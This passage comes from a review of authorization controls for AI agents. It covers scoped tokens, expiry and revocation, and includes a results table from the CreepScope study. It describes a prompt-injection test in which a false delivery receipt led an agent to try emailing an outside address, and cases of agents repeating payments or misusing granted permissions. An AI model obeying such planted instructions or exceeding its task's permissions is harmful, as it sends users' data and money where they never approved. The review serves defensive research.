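The researchers conclude that no single standard meets all eight requirements. Their ratings also imply that a company using all nine standards would still have only partial support for revocation and record-keeping. Short-lived tokens are therefore widely available, but a way to end them promptly is not. The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications and are inconsistent in places. For example, they rate MCP's support for revocation as partial in one comparison and absent in another.

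With their default settings, the popular agent-building toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements, so developers have to add these controls themselves.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested their own broker in 2,000 random simulations of a compromised helper agent. The helper could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with a broad bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker's tokens. The simulations did not include a language model, so they don't show how often a compromised helper would take the actions available to it.

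### Evidence on expiry

None of these results shows how much ending a token early helps. The broad token in Hagverdiyev's test already had an expiry, and the test didn't vary it. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker refused an expired token and a token derived from a revoked one, but these tests only checked that the broker behaved as specified. Suresh and Gao compared results with and without AgentCap, so the effect of its lifetime limit can't be separated from the effects of its call budget and other limits. Santos-Grueiro's experiments varied whether a service enforced a withdrawn approval, but not how long a token lasted.

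Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth leaves no permission behind once the task is done, but they didn't test this. Each rule in their design contains a tool, its expected arguments, any conditions, and the values and earlier results these depend on. The paper doesn't describe a use count, an expiry or a task state, so a second identical $300 payment would seem to match the same rule, unless the bank could recognise the repetition another way.

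One study does separate the effect of ending access early from the effect of narrowing its scope. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of granting the same agent its permissions. They measured leftover access by counting, at each step, the permissions still available after their last legitimate use. The averages cover 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps. The last column comes from a separate test with a live model.

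| Method | Permissions start | Permissions end | Average leftover access | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full access | all at the beginning | no automatic end | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| task scope | those the task needs, at the beginning | no automatic end | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| on demand | each when first needed | no automatic end | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| step lease | each when needed | after its step | 0 | 0 of 3 |

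The on-demand and step-lease methods differ only in that the step lease ends access automatically. Narrowing the scope from full access to the task's own permissions removed many permissions the task never needed, but leftover access stayed at 13. After the workflow ended, an average of 5.5 of the task's own permissions remained available under every method except the step lease.

In the live test, Qwen2 7B had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In the attacked runs, a false delivery receipt after the approved send contained an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 of these runs. The step lease blocked each attempt because the permission to send had already ended, and the model then archived the original message. The agent completed its required steps in all 24 runs, with and without attacks.

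These results are weak evidence for real systems. The step lease used the test's answer key to determine which permission each step needed, so the design guaranteed zero leftover access. A deployed system would have to predict those permissions and would make errors like those in Noyan's study. The live test covered one workflow and one older model, and repeating it three times gave identical outcomes. No scripted workflow needed the same permission twice or included a retry, so the study could not show how often ending access early interrupts legitimate work.

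Limiting the permission's scope to the approved recipient would also have stopped the attack under all four methods, because the second message went to a new address. A duplicate message to the approved recipient would test expiry better, because it would pass the scope check.

A more direct test of task-based expiry could submit the same request with two tokens of identical scope, one that expires when the task ends and one that expires at a fixed time. It would also have to count the legitimate requests that failed because a token expired too soon. None of these studies made that comparison.

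### Harm within the permitted task and time

In an early trial by Hagverdiyev, an agent made a legitimate payment twice. The credential's limits didn't block the second payment because the action and recipient were within scope and the task was still running. Hagverdiyev describes a fixed scope as a basic layer of protection beneath other defences, and says that preventing repeated payments may require a record of earlier actions. A later trial with such a record never reached its payment limit, so it didn't show whether the record helps.

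More exact rules limit this kind of harm but don't eliminate it. In another example from Sharma and colleagues, a user asks the agent to refund $10 that a friend just sent. The derived rule finds an incoming payment of exactly $10 and permits a refund to its sender. If a stranger had also sent $10 and that payment were listed first, the rule would permit a refund to the stranger. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous instructions as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm.

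How well early expiry protects against an attack also depends on when the attack arrives. If the false instruction in Yu and colleagues' mail test had reached the model just before the approved send, the permission to send would have been active. Their system checks the name of an action but generally not its arguments, so a message could have gone to the wrong address. They present expiry as a complement to checks on individual calls and say later work must test whether leftover access predicts harm.

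Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is, and leaves the misuse of granted permissions to monitoring. Dantuluri and Sundi similarly aim to confine a hijacked agent to the authority it was granted. With their broker, a compromised helper could still perform 1.5 actions on average, and if one of those is paying a supplier, the helper can misuse that permission while its token is valid.
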